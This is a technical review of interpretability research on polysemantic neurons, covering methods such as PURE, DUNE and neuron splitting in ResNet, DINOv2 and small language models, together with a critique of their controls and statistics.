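Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes. Three more images showed a net-like pattern but were too few to keep. The procedure kept only 52 of the 100 images, so the clean separation between apples and sports partly reflects which images it discarded. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes and scuba divers, and its images formed one cluster or two depending on the cut-off distance. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously in such cases.

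The researchers also tested the concept vectors on eight people. Four of the ten questions showed images for one concept vector plus an intruder from another vector of the same neuron, and the participants found every intruder. In the other six, participants labeled concepts or judged the researchers' labels, and they agreed with those labels 97% of the time. People can therefore see what the images in a group have in common, but the test doesn't show how the network processes them.

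Dreyer and colleagues compared the two ways of describing an image by applying k-means to each. To score the clusters, they cropped each image to the part responsible for the neuron's activation and passed the crop to CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions, which turns it into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, so a good split should have small distances between embeddings within a cluster and large ones between clusters.

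Clusters based on attribution profiles scored better than clusters based on activations in all three ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues also clustered the crops by their DINOv2 embeddings, which they regarded as an ideal visual separation, and the attribution profiles scored almost as well. Distances between profiles also correlated more strongly with CLIP distances than distances between activations did.

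Their explanation is that a layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph. Neuron #1028, for example, responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations but don't affect this neuron much, so its attribution profile mostly leaves them out.

This is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The activations come from the neuron's own layer and the profiles from the layer below. The profiles also leave out parts of the image that don't feed the neuron and weight the remaining units by their influence on it. A useful third condition would be the activations of the layer below, taken only where the neuron responds. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the neuron's weights and how much from using only the relevant part of the image.

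### Three, four and five clusters

The profiles still had an advantage over activations when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of clusters, k, to 3, 4 and 5. Distances within clusters generally fell as k rose, as they would for almost any data. Distances between clusters often fell too, which the researchers took as a sign that most neurons are rather monosemantic.

A neuron with two perfectly good groups would show the same fall. Suppose it has 50 images in each group, with a distance of 1 between images in the same group and 2 between images in different groups. At k = 2, the average distance between clusters is 2. At k = 4, k-means has to cut each group in half, so 1,250 pairs of similar images now count as pairs from different clusters. The 2,500 pairs from different groups are still 2 apart, and the average falls to

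(2,500 × 2 + 1,250 × 1) / 3,750 ≈ 1.67.

Four equally distinct groups would have kept the average at 2, so its fall is evidence that most neurons don't have four or five well-separated groups of images. The fall doesn't show whether a neuron has one group or two.

### What agreement with CLIP measures

Dreyer and colleagues formed the profile clusters without using CLIP, a model independent of the ResNet. Images with similar profiles still tend to be similar according to CLIP, so the clusters are not arbitrary, and people will often find them easy to name.

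The comparison doesn't establish whether the clusters correspond to separate circuits. DINOv2 got the best score, but its clusters contain no information about how the ResNet computes anything, so the score can't be a test of mechanism.

The profiles could also agree with CLIP because boars and lipsticks look different, in which case the profiles might separate for almost any neuron. Dreyer and colleagues didn't check this by permuting the weights or using another neuron's weights. They also didn't switch off the units that supply the lipstick signal to see whether the response to boars remains.

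The researchers crop each image using layer-wise relevance propagation from the same neuron before showing it to CLIP, so the attribution method influences both the clusters and the pictures used to judge them. This makes the score less independent than it looks, but it probably matters less than the missing controls, since a crop containing a boar still looks like a boar however the researchers chose it.

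Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed such models are ideal judges of interpretability, and they call for controlled tests or human feedback. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a later paper co-written by Dreyer, compared measures of polysemanticity with people's judgements. A measure of how much more alike a neuron's images become once split into groups matched those judgements less well than a measure of how much the groups' average embeddings differ in direction.

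### Lacewings, buckeyes and triangles

Some of the most useful cases in *PURE* are those where the profile clusters disagree with CLIP. Many of the top images for neuron #614 show lacewings, a kind of insect, and many of those for #1055 show buckeyes, the nuts of a tree. For both neurons, the profiles of images from that class are extremely close together, so k-means puts the class in one cluster and mixes everything else in the other, even if the rest contains further distinct groups.

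The same problem occurs with activations for these two neurons, and also for #143 (custard apples) and #385 (shoji, Japanese paper screens). This isn't surprising in a layer so close to the output, where images of one class should activate many of the same units. One could limit the number of images per class and repeat the clustering. If the boundary moved, the original split was mostly a result of which photographs happened to be in the top 100.

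The lacewing cluster may still describe the network correctly, because lacewing images activate the neuron through nearly identical sets of upstream units. The mismatch with CLIP shows that the split isn't the most obvious visual one, but that would be an error only if the method were meant to sort images by appearance.

Neuron #271 shows the opposite pattern. It seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dog images from the windmill images, but their attribution profiles are close together. If the neuron is a triangle detector, the profiles are right and the measure Dreyer and colleagues used to evaluate them is wrong. The same may be true of #1032, which seems to respond to lines spreading out from a point, while CLIP groups its images by the object they show. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate images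 by how they look or by how the model treats them. Finding circuits requires separating them by how the model treats them.

A similar ambiguity arises in models that process both images and text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a neuron that responds to doughnuts and carrots polysemantic, but adds that the distinction between polysemantic and monosemantic neurons isn't always clear, because a broader concept may cover several narrower ones. "Food" would cover both here. It would help to know whether the same upstream units activate the neuron in both cases, though a single food detector could also be activated through two separate routes.

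### An index calibrated against chance

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, by Gupta and Kumar, tries to provide the statistical comparison that *PURE* lacks. It clusters CLIP embeddings of image patches instead of attribution profiles, so a high index is evidence about what activates a neuron, not about the path the signal takes through the network.

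Gupta and Kumar examined ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. For each channel, they took the 50 most strongly activating patches, clustered their embeddings and computed three scores:

- S is the silhouette score of the best clustering with two to five clusters.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.
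- D measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. For each one, it takes the similarity of the best-matching text out of 1,602 and subtracts the similarity of the second best, then averages over the clusters.

They compared each score X with 20 null samples, which have mean μ and standard deviation s. The calibrated score is

X̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(X − μ)/s)),

and the index is the product Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂. A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, so a neuron at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. Gupta and Kumar describe the product as a logical AND, but it is a lenient one. A neuron with no more clustering than chance could still reach 0.5, four times the chance level, by scoring near the maximum on the other two components.

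The paper's main result is how well the index distinguishes real neurons from null data. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | Last group of layers ("layer4") | Group before it ("layer3") |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Ŝ only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q̂ only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
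| D̂ only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

The paper's text at one point gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4, which conflicts with the table and with the figure of about 0.99 in the introduction.

The perfect result for Ŝ is a reason to doubt the calibration. The null samples are the rotated copies discussed earlier, which contain the same clusters as the real data, so Ŝ should be about 0.5 for every neuron. The calculation behind the table must therefore differ from the one the paper describes.

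Another weakness of the null model for Q is that it shuffles the cluster labels, which tests whether CLIP's clusters are related to image classes. They almost always will be, because CLIP embeds images of the same class similarly. Fifty patches picked at random, without reference to any neuron, would probably pass too. A better null model would use random patches, or the top patches of other neurons.

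The index was higher in layer4 than in layer3, with the median layer4 channel scoring above three quarters of layer3 channels. Gupta and Kumar concluded that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But at least part of the difference could come from textures being harder to name than objects. Q and D are both higher for clusters that match an object class or have an obvious name, and the highest-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 respond to dog faces and car wheels.

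The rankings were also unstable. Using only the 40 strongest of the 50 patches gave a ranking that correlated just 0.42 with the original. Changing the text model that names the clusters gave a correlation of 0.21 for D.

### Swapping patches

Gupta and Kumar also edited images for ten high-scoring neurons in layer4, replacing the patch that activated each neuron most strongly and measuring the change in activation at that position. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Inserting the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. A fourth control, which altered a different region, also did not raise the activation.

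Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the clusters are real causes of the neuron's activity. The experiment does show that the patch's content and position matter. But the drop for the other cluster is odd, because every patch in both clusters was among the neuron's 50 strongest. Replacing a boar with a lipstick should therefore leave the neuron strongly active. Perhaps the neuron also needs a suitable background, and a lipstick pasted into a forest may be a poor stimulus even for a lipstick detector.

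Changing pixels can alter every unit between the image and the neuron, so the experiment can't show whether the two kinds of patch affect the neuron through different units.

### Circuits for a single image

Two other methods start from one image and look for the parts of the network that matter for it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), by Kwon, Lee and Choi, begins with the neurons whose activation on the image is in the top 1% across the dataset. It sets each of these to zero and records which neurons in the next layer become less active. It keeps a connection if the drop is unusually large and the two neurons share enough of their top images, then repeats the process from the newly connected neurons. For one photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

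In four networks, Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting all their neurons to zero. The score for the image's class fell by 8.60 on average, from about 18.2. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35, and zeroing neurons outside the circuits lowered it by 1.74. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter for the class score, but because the test zeroes all the circuits together, it can't show whether a neuron shared by the flag and clock circuits does something different in each.

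The rule about shared images even makes such neurons harder to find. If half of a neuron's top images show lipsticks and half show boars, an upstream lipstick detector can share at most half of its top images with that neuron. *Granular Concept Circuits* warns that a strict threshold could remove valid connections in polysemantic networks, so it sets the threshold at the layer's average.

In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) prune the network separately for each image. They make altered copies of the image, then remove as many weights as they can from each layer while keeping the layer's output on those copies nearly the same. They could remove 95% or more of the weights in some of ResNet-50's final layers. Researchers can then use only the remaining weights to visualize what a neuron detects.

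In a toy test, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a network to recognise points inside either of two circles. Visualizing its output neuron always gave points near the centre of the larger circle. After they pruned the network for a point in the smaller circle, the visualization moved there. They also applied the method to ResNet-50's output neuron for "lighter", using two photographs that the network had misclassified as lighters. The ordinary visualization was uninformative, but the pruned versions showed a match head for one photograph and flames for the other.

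In a study with 24 volunteers, people correctly identified the image region that activated a neuron 69.8% of the time with pruning, compared with 56.7% without it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues conjecture that pruning helps by removing the connections for a neuron's other concepts, but they say the method isn't designed to find circuits. One could test the idea by pruning ResNet-50 for many lipstick and boar images and comparing which of neuron #1929's incoming weights survive. The surviving weights would probably differ somewhat even if the neuron had only one pathway, because different sets of weights may reproduce a layer's output equally well.

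### How common are such neurons?

In *PURE*, Dreyer and colleagues clustered the CLIP embeddings of each ResNet-50 neuron's crops into two groups, then subtracted the average distance within groups from the average distance between them. The difference was especially large for "a few hundred of the 2048 neurons", or very roughly 15% if a few hundred means 300.

K-means produces a positive difference even when there are no real groups. If crops were spread evenly along a line of length 1 and split at the middle, the average distance would be 1/2 between crops in different halves and 1/6 between crops in the same half, a difference of 1/3. Dreyer and colleagues gave no cut-off or null distribution, so the estimate depends on the threshold a reader chooses from their plot. It also measures how different the images look, not how many neurons have distinct clusters of attribution profiles.

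Their own examples suggest a share higher than 15%. They picked five ResNet-50 neurons at random and judged three to be polysemantic. If the true share were 15%, a random five would include three or more only about 3% of the time. Five neurons are too few for an estimate, but inspecting the images by eye seems to count more neurons as polysemantic than looking for a large difference in CLIP distances.

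Other studies give different answers. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, but gave no count. The hand inspection and the analysis of lower activations described earlier put the share at 31% and about 85% respectively, in other settings. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares the average profiles of different classes, but it uses hand-chosen thresholds and reports no overall share.

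These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. None of them is a count of neurons with several circuits. The closest profile-based figure to such a count is Bağcı and colleagues' 673 of 768 neurons, but it lacks a null model.

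## Can a neuron be split into separate units without changing the network?

The virtual neurons that Dreyer and colleagues made from their clusters are only labels for photographs. Researchers can't switch one off or optimise an image for it, because the network contains no such unit. Two later methods create actual units, called *subunits*, by dividing a neuron's incoming weights among them. The methods then add the subunits' outputs, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before.

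This is possible because a pre-activation is a sum. If a neuron's weights are w = w′ + w″, then for any upstream activations a,

w · a = w′ · a + w″ · a.

The addition has to come before the nonlinear function. If two subunits have pre-activations of 2 and −1, adding first gives ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but applying the ReLU to each one first gives 2 + 0 = 2.

### Splitting a channel between two classes

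Hesse and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels to look for channels to split in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on that dataset. They counted a channel as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3% of the layer's attribution to that class's score in more than 75% of the class's training images. A channel relevant to two classes is only a candidate for splitting, because the classes may share a feature, as two dog breeds might.

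For each candidate channel, they compute an attribution profile on every training image of the two classes by multiplying gradient by activation and summing over positions. They then average the profiles within each class and call the channel polysemantic for that pair if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5.

They picked the threshold by hand, after comparing the profile similarities with how closely related the class names are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Almost all the pairs with a similarity below 0.5 had unrelated names, so the method is unlikely to split a dog detector between two breeds. But as with lipstick and boars, the profiles of unrelated objects might differ for almost any channel that responds to both.

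To split a channel, Hesse and colleagues make three copies of its weights. They delete from the first copy the weights that matter mainly for the second class, and from the second copy those that matter mainly for the first. The third copy, the *residual*, keeps only the weights that belong to neither class in particular. The network then adds the first two channels and subtracts the third. If p and q are the weights for the two classes and s the shared ones, the result is

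(p + s) + (q + s) − s = p + q + s,

which is the original set of weights.

A number ρ between 0 and 1 controls how much more a weight must contribute to one class than to the other before the method assigns it to that class. The method sets ρ automatically to maximize each new channel's activity on its own class relative to the other channel's.

Channel #1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two average profiles have a similarity of 0.47. On new images, one subunit closely followed the original channel's activation for clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Because the subunits are real units, Hesse and colleagues could optimise images for them. The image for the original channel mixed parts of clocks with cauliflower patterns, while the images for the subunits mostly separated the two. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock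 subunit's image, perhaps because the subunits still share many weights.

The next table gives the averages over all the channels that met the criterion, as percentages of the original channel's activation.

| Images | First subunit | Second subunit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the two negative numbers in the table. The first subunit plus the second minus the residual should equal 100% on every image. The table is more likely to be right, because its rows come to 105% and 104%, while the text's version would give 93% and 116%. The paper doesn't explain why the table's totals are a few percent over 100%.

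Some of the separation between the subunits follows from how they are constructed. Suppose rᵢ and sᵢ are the average contributions of weight i on the first and second class, and each weight goes to the class where its contribution is larger. The first subunit's average on its own class then exceeds its average on the other class by the sum of rᵢ − sᵢ over the weights it received. Every term is positive, so the first subunit must respond more to its own class on the training images, whichever channel and classes the researcher chooses.

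The size of the difference isn't guaranteed. Hesse and colleagues measured it on validation images, so the result also shows that the average profiles carry over to new photographs of the same classes. They reported no comparison with a random split.

Class averages also hide variation within a class. If clocks activated the channel through two separate routes, the average would combine both routes into one profile. Hesse and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They applied it only to pairs of concepts and expect it to work better in late layers, where channels correspond more closely to classes.

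### How DUNE divides the weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, remove the need for class labels and the residual, and allow any number of subunits. They first called their method ELUDe and later renamed it DUNE. For each neuron, it works as follows:

1. Collect the samples that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Multiply each upstream activation by its weight, and rescale the resulting profile to length 1.
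3. Cluster the profiles with HDBSCAN, which leaves ambiguous samples out.
4. Average the profiles in each cluster, giving more weight to samples that clearly belong, and rescale the average to length 1.
5. For each upstream unit, compare the size of its entry in the different averages, ignoring the sign. If one cluster or group of clusters stands clearly above the others, divide the weight equally within that group. Otherwise, divide it equally among all the subunits.
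6. Give each subunit a share of the bias equal to its average share of the weights.
7. Add the subunits' outputs to recover the neuron's pre-activation.

The margin ρ determines what "clearly" means in step 5. A group of clusters wins a weight if ρ times the smallest entry inside the group is larger than the largest entry outside it. Suppose there are three clusters and ρ is 0.5. If an upstream unit's entries are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the first two clusters win together, because half of 0.5 is more than 0.1. Their subunits each get half the weight, and the third subunit gets none. If the entries are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, no group wins, and each subunit gets a third of the weight. DUNE tries twenty values of ρ for every neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most strongly to its own cluster relative to the others.

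Two settings affect what the clusters mean. In the main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and kept each neuron's 400,000 strongest samples. These make up about 16% of all samples, so they include many moderate responses. Bağcı and colleagues also set HDBSCAN to select the smallest groups at the tips of its tree instead of the most stable ones, which makes it more likely to split a neuron into many parts.

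The layer they split in DINOv2 has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. In this type of transformer, those are the dimensions of the last projection in a block, which normally adds its outputs directly to the residual stream. The 3,072 inputs come from a nonlinear function, so the entries in a profile refer to well-defined units. But the 768 "neurons" would be coordinates of what the layer adds to the stream, and no nonlinear function singles them out. The objection about the choice of basis therefore applies more strongly to them than to the ResNet channels that Hesse and colleagues split, which feed into a ReLU.

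### Every split is exact

DUNE reproduces the original network's outputs up to rounding errors. This is useful, but it can't be evidence that the clusters are real, because the same neuron can be split in different ways. The toy neuron, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and a bias of −1, can be split into (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) or into (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), with a bias of −½ for every subunit. Both pairs add up to the original weights and bias.

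| Input | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | Sum | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kind B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Both splits are exact on all possible inputs, but only the first separates A from B. The second separates inputs that turn on x₁ and x₃ from inputs that turn on x₂ and x₄, and this network receives neither kind. A split into (5, −3, 0, 0) and (−4, 4, 1, 1) would also be exact. With K subunits, a researcher can choose all but one of the weight lists freely and set the last to the original weights minus the sum of the others.

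PCA with all its components also reconstructs the DINOv2 layer exactly and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. But Bağcı and colleagues found that its components were less coherent than the original neurons. On their main measure, the components scored 23 out of 100 and the neurons scored 36.

When a neuron is split without changing the network, later layers still receive only the sum of the new units' outputs, through the same outgoing weights. The split therefore can't show that the neuron's output has separate uses.

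The toy neuron also shows why successful separation doesn't establish that two distinct clusters exist. Suppose its inputs range continuously from A to B. Photographs of one class lie a fifth of the way along, with the profile (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and those of another lie four fifths of the way along, with the profile (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The profiles' similarity is 0.64/1.36, or 0.47, so Hesse and colleagues' criterion would count the neuron as polysemantic. The subunits (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have 110% and −10% of the original activation on the first class, and these percentages are reversed on the second.

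These numbers are close to the measured ones because I could place the classes anywhere, so the match isn't evidence that clocks and cauliflowers lie on a continuum.

 The example shows only that figures of this size are compatible with one.

### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with seven kinds of sparse autoencoder and with a transcoder, which is a network trained to predict a layer's output from its input using a few active features. They matched the number of units, at about eight for each original neuron. Their measures were:

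- *Coherence*: the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. It compares them using the DINOv2 layer's own activations at the position where the unit is most active.
- *Judges' preference*: how often a unit's nine strongest images won a comparison with those of a unit from another method. Three vision-language models decided which set was more coherent.
- *Accuracy*: how well a classifier works on ImageNet when it receives the reconstructed activations.
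- *R²*: the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the method reconstructs.

The table shows the results for the original neurons, four of the autoencoders, the transcoder and DUNE.

| Method | Coherence | Judges' preference | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 45.4% | 84.3% | 100% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 50.6 | 58.3% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 52.7% | 82.1% | 88.7% |
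| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 62.2% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 60.4% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Transcoder | 50.4 | 37.2% | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 67.0% | 84.3% | 100% |

The last two columns follow from how DUNE is constructed, so a meaningless split would score just as well on them. The first two are evidence about the subunits. DUNE's subunits are clearly more coherent than the original neurons and, by these measures, more coherent than the autoencoders' features.

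The size of the advantage depends on the measure. When Bağcı and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model, to compare each unit's 30 strongest images, DUNE's lead over the Matching Pursuit autoencoder shrank to 2.5 points (68.0 against 65.5). On a second CLIP measure, the distance between two groups of those images, the two methods were nearly tied. Semi-NMF is a simpler method that approximates the activations by a weighted sum of learned patterns, with weights that can't be negative. The judges preferred it to DUNE on this model, even though its units scored below the original neurons on the first CLIP measure.

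Another measure, SIM@1, scores how well a concept predicts a unit's activation, including its weaker activations. The original neurons scored 10.5 and DUNE's subunits scored 34.1. With about four units per neuron, DUNE scored 28.6, below all four autoencoders in the table, which scored 32.4 to 40.4. When the autoencoders had about sixteen units per neuron and DUNE had about eleven, DUNE scored 36.2 and the autoencoders scored 23.6 to 30.2.

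The results also varied between models. On ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, splitting the neurons raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7 but SIM@1 only from 18.2 to 18.5. The best autoencoder reached a SIM@1 of 33.0, and the judges preferred three of the four autoencoders to DUNE.

DUNE's repeated runs were 92% similar, compared with 87% for the most stable autoencoder and 13% for the least stable. But PCA, which like DUNE has no random starting point, scored 100%.

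### Random splits, k-means and the margin

Bağcı and colleagues ran their comparison with random splits at both four and eight subunits per neuron. They also replaced HDBSCAN with k-means and tried clustering the layer's raw activations and using the cluster centres as new directions. Judges' rank in the table covers only these five methods.

| Method | Coherence | SIM@1 | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
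| Random groups of weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Raw activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Raw activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Attribution profiles, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Attribution profiles, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

The random split is an easy baseline to beat. Randomly dividing 3,072 weights into eight groups puts about 384 in each, including some from the upstream units for every concept. Each random subunit is therefore roughly a weaker, noisier copy of the whole neuron. The images that activate it most should be about as mixed as the whole neuron's, and the random subunits' coherence score of 35.7 is almost the same as the original neurons' 36.2.

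A harder test would split one neuron using the groups of upstream units found for another. Upstream units that detect parts of a dog tend to be active together regardless of which neuron receives their output, so groups taken from another neuron might also produce coherent subunits. If they did, the clusters would mainly describe which upstream units are active together, not how a particular neuron uses them. Bağcı and colleagues report neither this kind of test nor one with permuted weights.

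K-means would return eight groups per neuron even if the samples formed a continuum, yet it achieved more than half of DUNE's gain in coherence over the random split, and a slightly higher SIM@1. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on finding dense regions with gaps between them. HDBSCAN's further gain in coherence could come from real gaps or from leaving ambiguous samples out of the averages.

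The coherence measure can overrate methods based on raw activations. These methods scored about 80, far above DUNE, but the judges ranked them below both methods based on profiles. Bağcı and colleagues say the high scores are expected because these methods build their units in the same activation space that the measure uses. DUNE builds its subunits from the layer below, so the problem should affect it less, but the two layers' activations are still closely related.

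The margin, ρ, made surprisingly little difference except at 1. In a version with about four subunits per neuron, Bağcı and colleagues set ρ to the same value for every neuron. Coherence stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for every value from 0.05 to 0.95, then fell to 50.1 at 1. At 0.05, a group receives a weight only if its entries are more than twenty times as large as any entry outside the group. The separation therefore seems to depend mostly on upstream units that contribute to some clusters and hardly at all to the others.

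### Removing objects from captions

An intervention can distinguish splits that are equally exact. Setting the toy subunit (1, 1, 0, 0) to zero leaves a pre-activation of −0.5 on an A input, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the response to A disappears. On a B input, the remaining pre-activation is 1.5, so the response to B remains. Setting (1, 0, 1, 0) to zero instead leaves a pre-activation of 0.5 on both kinds of input, which weakens the two responses equally.

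In the first case, the response to B rises from 1 to 1.5 because the deleted subunit had been contributing −0.5. Similarly, the −21% reported by Hesse and colleagues implies that deleting the first subunit would raise the channel's pre-activation on images of the second class by about a fifth.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this kind of intervention in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They split a layer of its image encoder into subunits and suppressed those that supported a particular object. In one photograph of a dog on a motorcycle, suppressing the dog subunits produced a caption about a man on a motorcycle. In other examples, the caption changed from a pizza to a flatbread and from a train to a tractor.

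They also ran a larger test on 2,955 pairs of an image and an object mentioned in its caption. For each pair, they asked the model whether the object was present and used gradient times activation to find the units that favoured "Yes" over "No". They then set those units to zero or to a multiple of their maximum activation, and a vision-language model judged whether the object had disappeared from the new caption. The overall score is the share of target objects removed times the share of other objects retained. The table below gives the best setting for each of four methods.

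| Method | Target removed | Other objects retained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 47.5% | 64.0% | 30.4 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |

Deleting each object from the caption with a probability of one half would score 25. The original neurons scored no higher than that. DUNE did, but it still lost almost half of the other objects. DUNE worked best when the researchers set its subunits to zero, while the other methods worked best when they pushed units to strongly negative values.

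Inserting the Archetypal autoencoder without suppressing anything removed about 20% of the other objects from the captions, because its reconstruction was imperfect. With DUNE, which is exact, 3% were missing, the same as with the original model.

The steering test is better evidence for the subunits than the reconstruction scores, since a split that mixed dogs with motorcycles in every subunit shouldn't have helped. But Bağcı and colleagues didn't run the test on a random split, or on one with groups taken from other neurons. The test also suppresses many subunits across the layer at once, chosen by their effect on one question. It therefore shows that the subunits make it easier to separate objects within the layer, but not that any one neuron contains two distinct pathways.

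### Redundant and dense subunits

DUNE splits each neuron independently, so subunits of different neurons may respond to the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and suggest removing subunits whose activations are highly correlated. This would generally make the split inexact, because a subunit can be dropped from the sum without error only if another can reproduce its output perfectly.

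The subunits are also dense, meaning that most of them respond at least weakly to most inputs. The toy subunit for A, for example, gives −0.5 even on a pure B input. Most of the autoencoders, by contrast, had a target of 20 active features per sample. Bağcı and colleagues note that when representations are as dense as DUNE's, a low threshold for counting a unit as active can include weak responses unlike its strongest ones. Labels based on a subunit's top images may therefore describe only part of what it does.

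The judges' scores have a similar limitation, since the judges saw only nine images per unit. Bağcı and colleagues used the three models as stand-ins for human evaluators and told them to count images as coherent if they shared an object, colour or texture. A high score therefore means only that the images that activate a unit most strongly have something visible in common.

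## What has been found in language models?

A neuron in a language model has an activation at every token, so one long document can supply thousands of samples. Some researchers have clustered a neuron's attribution profiles at these tokens, as others did for image classifiers. Others have clustered the texts that activate a neuron, or descriptions of those texts, and still others have looked for neurons that matter for more than one task. Researchers tend to call all three kinds of result polysemanticity, which makes the findings look more alike than they are. Only the first method gives information about how a signal reaches the neuron.

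### Neuron embeddings in GPT-2 small

Foote clustered profiles for every neuron in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, using up to 100 examples per neuron from 10,000 web texts. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, each with a recognisable theme. Two of them concerned numbers of events and were close together in the tree of merges. Foote reports that neurons with several related but distinct behaviours are quite common in this model.

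Foote presents the neuron mentioned earlier, whose common behaviour outnumbers a rare one almost 50 to 1, as a different type. With at most 100 examples, the rare cluster can contain only about two texts. Foote is right that someone reading a list of top examples would probably miss them. But two texts are very little evidence for a second pathway, particularly if they come from similar documents. The obvious next step is to search a much larger collection for texts with similar profiles to those two.

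For the model as a whole, Foote gives only the typical distances within and between clusters, 0.21 and 0.73. Foote proposes the number of clusters as a measure of polysemanticity but does not report how many neurons have one cluster and how many have several. Without those counts, one cannot estimate how common multiple pathways are.

### How much of a cluster is the activating word?

Foote computes each profile from the vector that the neuron receives at the token where it activates most. That vector still contains information about the token itself, as well as what earlier layers have added from the context. Two texts that activate the neuron at the same word therefore have similar profiles to begin with.

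A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each profile is the sum of two orthogonal parts, one that depends only on the token and one that depends only on the context. Let s be the token part's share of the profile's squared length. Two samples then have a cosine similarity of s if they share a token but have unrelated contexts, and 1 − s if they share a context but have unrelated tokens. At Foote's cut-off, samples merge if their similarity is above 0.5, so they will cluster by token if s is 0.6 and by context if s is 0.4.

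In the layer-7 neuron, examples with the same activating token merged first. These small groups then merged into larger clusters that contained different wordings of the same idea, so the final clusters group more than identical tokens. A cluster of near-synonyms could still come mostly from the token part, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors even before any context is added.

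This would be easy to test. Researchers could sort the samples by activating token and check how closely the resulting groups match the clusters. They could also subtract each token's average profile and cluster what remains, although this needs several samples per token. A third option is to replace the vector's coordinates with the components that wrote to it. The token's own embedding then becomes a single entry in the profile, which researchers can leave out.

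Even if the clusters follow words, they may describe real pathways. A neuron that fires on "bank" and on "wail" could well receive the two words through different upstream units. But the finding would be much less interesting, because different words activate different units almost everywhere in a language model, so the profiles of many neurons would separate in the same way.

### Splitting units in Gemma and Qwen

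Bağcı and colleagues applied their method DUNE, which divides a unit's incoming weights among subunits, to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. Each "neuron" they split is one coordinate of what a layer writes to the residual stream. By the argument from rotations, such a coordinate may respond to many unrelated things simply because of how the axes are oriented.

For each unit, Bağcı and colleagues kept the 100,000 strongest samples from roughly two billion tokens, or about one token in 20,000. In the main image experiment, they kept 16%. The language results therefore describe only the very top of each unit's range.

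They found about 26 to 28 clusters per unit, depending on the model and layer, compared with about eight in the image model. As before, they chose the settings to match the sparse autoencoders, so these numbers aren't estimates of how many pathways exist. Still, one would expect many small, dense clusters if each common word formed its own.

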